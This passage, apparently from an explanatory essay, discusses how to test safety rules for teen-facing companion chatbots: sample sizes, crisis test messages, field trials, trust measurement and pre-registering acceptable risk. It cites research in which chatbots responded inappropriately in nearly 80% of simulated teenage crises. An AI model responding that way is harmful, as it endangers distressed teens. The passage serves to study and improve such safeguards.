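Dangerous replies may also be too rare to appear in a trial of this size. If 2 replies in 1,000 are dangerous, the chance that a set of 356 contains none is

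0.998³⁵⁶ ≈ 0.49

or about 49%. To detect a fall from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, clinicians would have to score about 23,500 replies for each version. They could get more from their time by using test messages that often cause failures. Saha and colleagues cite research in which companion chatbots responded inappropriately in nearly 80% of simulated teenage crises. If a new rule cut that rate to 70%, about 294 replies for each version would be enough to detect it, and no teen would have to be in danger.

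Clinicians would still be scoring the replies, not what teens did after reading them. If both versions passed the clinicians' review, a company could release each to a random half of its teenage users and ask volunteers some weeks later whether they had spoken to anyone. In the company's usage data, a fall in messages about self-harm could mean that fewer teens were in distress, or that they had stopped telling this chatbot about it. The company should repeat the measurements after several months, when users have had time to find ways around the rule.

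Trust is difficult to measure for a similar reason. Saha and colleagues report that one scale of children's trust in AI did not reliably measure everything it was meant to. A high score can also reflect misplaced trust, like that of the pupil in Ozturk's workshops who trusted a deliberately wrong chatbot. A better test would mix correct and incorrect replies and check whether teens trusted the correct ones more.

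The trial might find that teens prefer the version written with other teens while clinicians consider it riskier. Before anyone sees the results, the organisers should therefore publish how much additional risk, if any, they would accept in exchange for a more helpful reply. Otherwise a company could wait for both sets of scores and report only the set that favoured the rule it already wanted.
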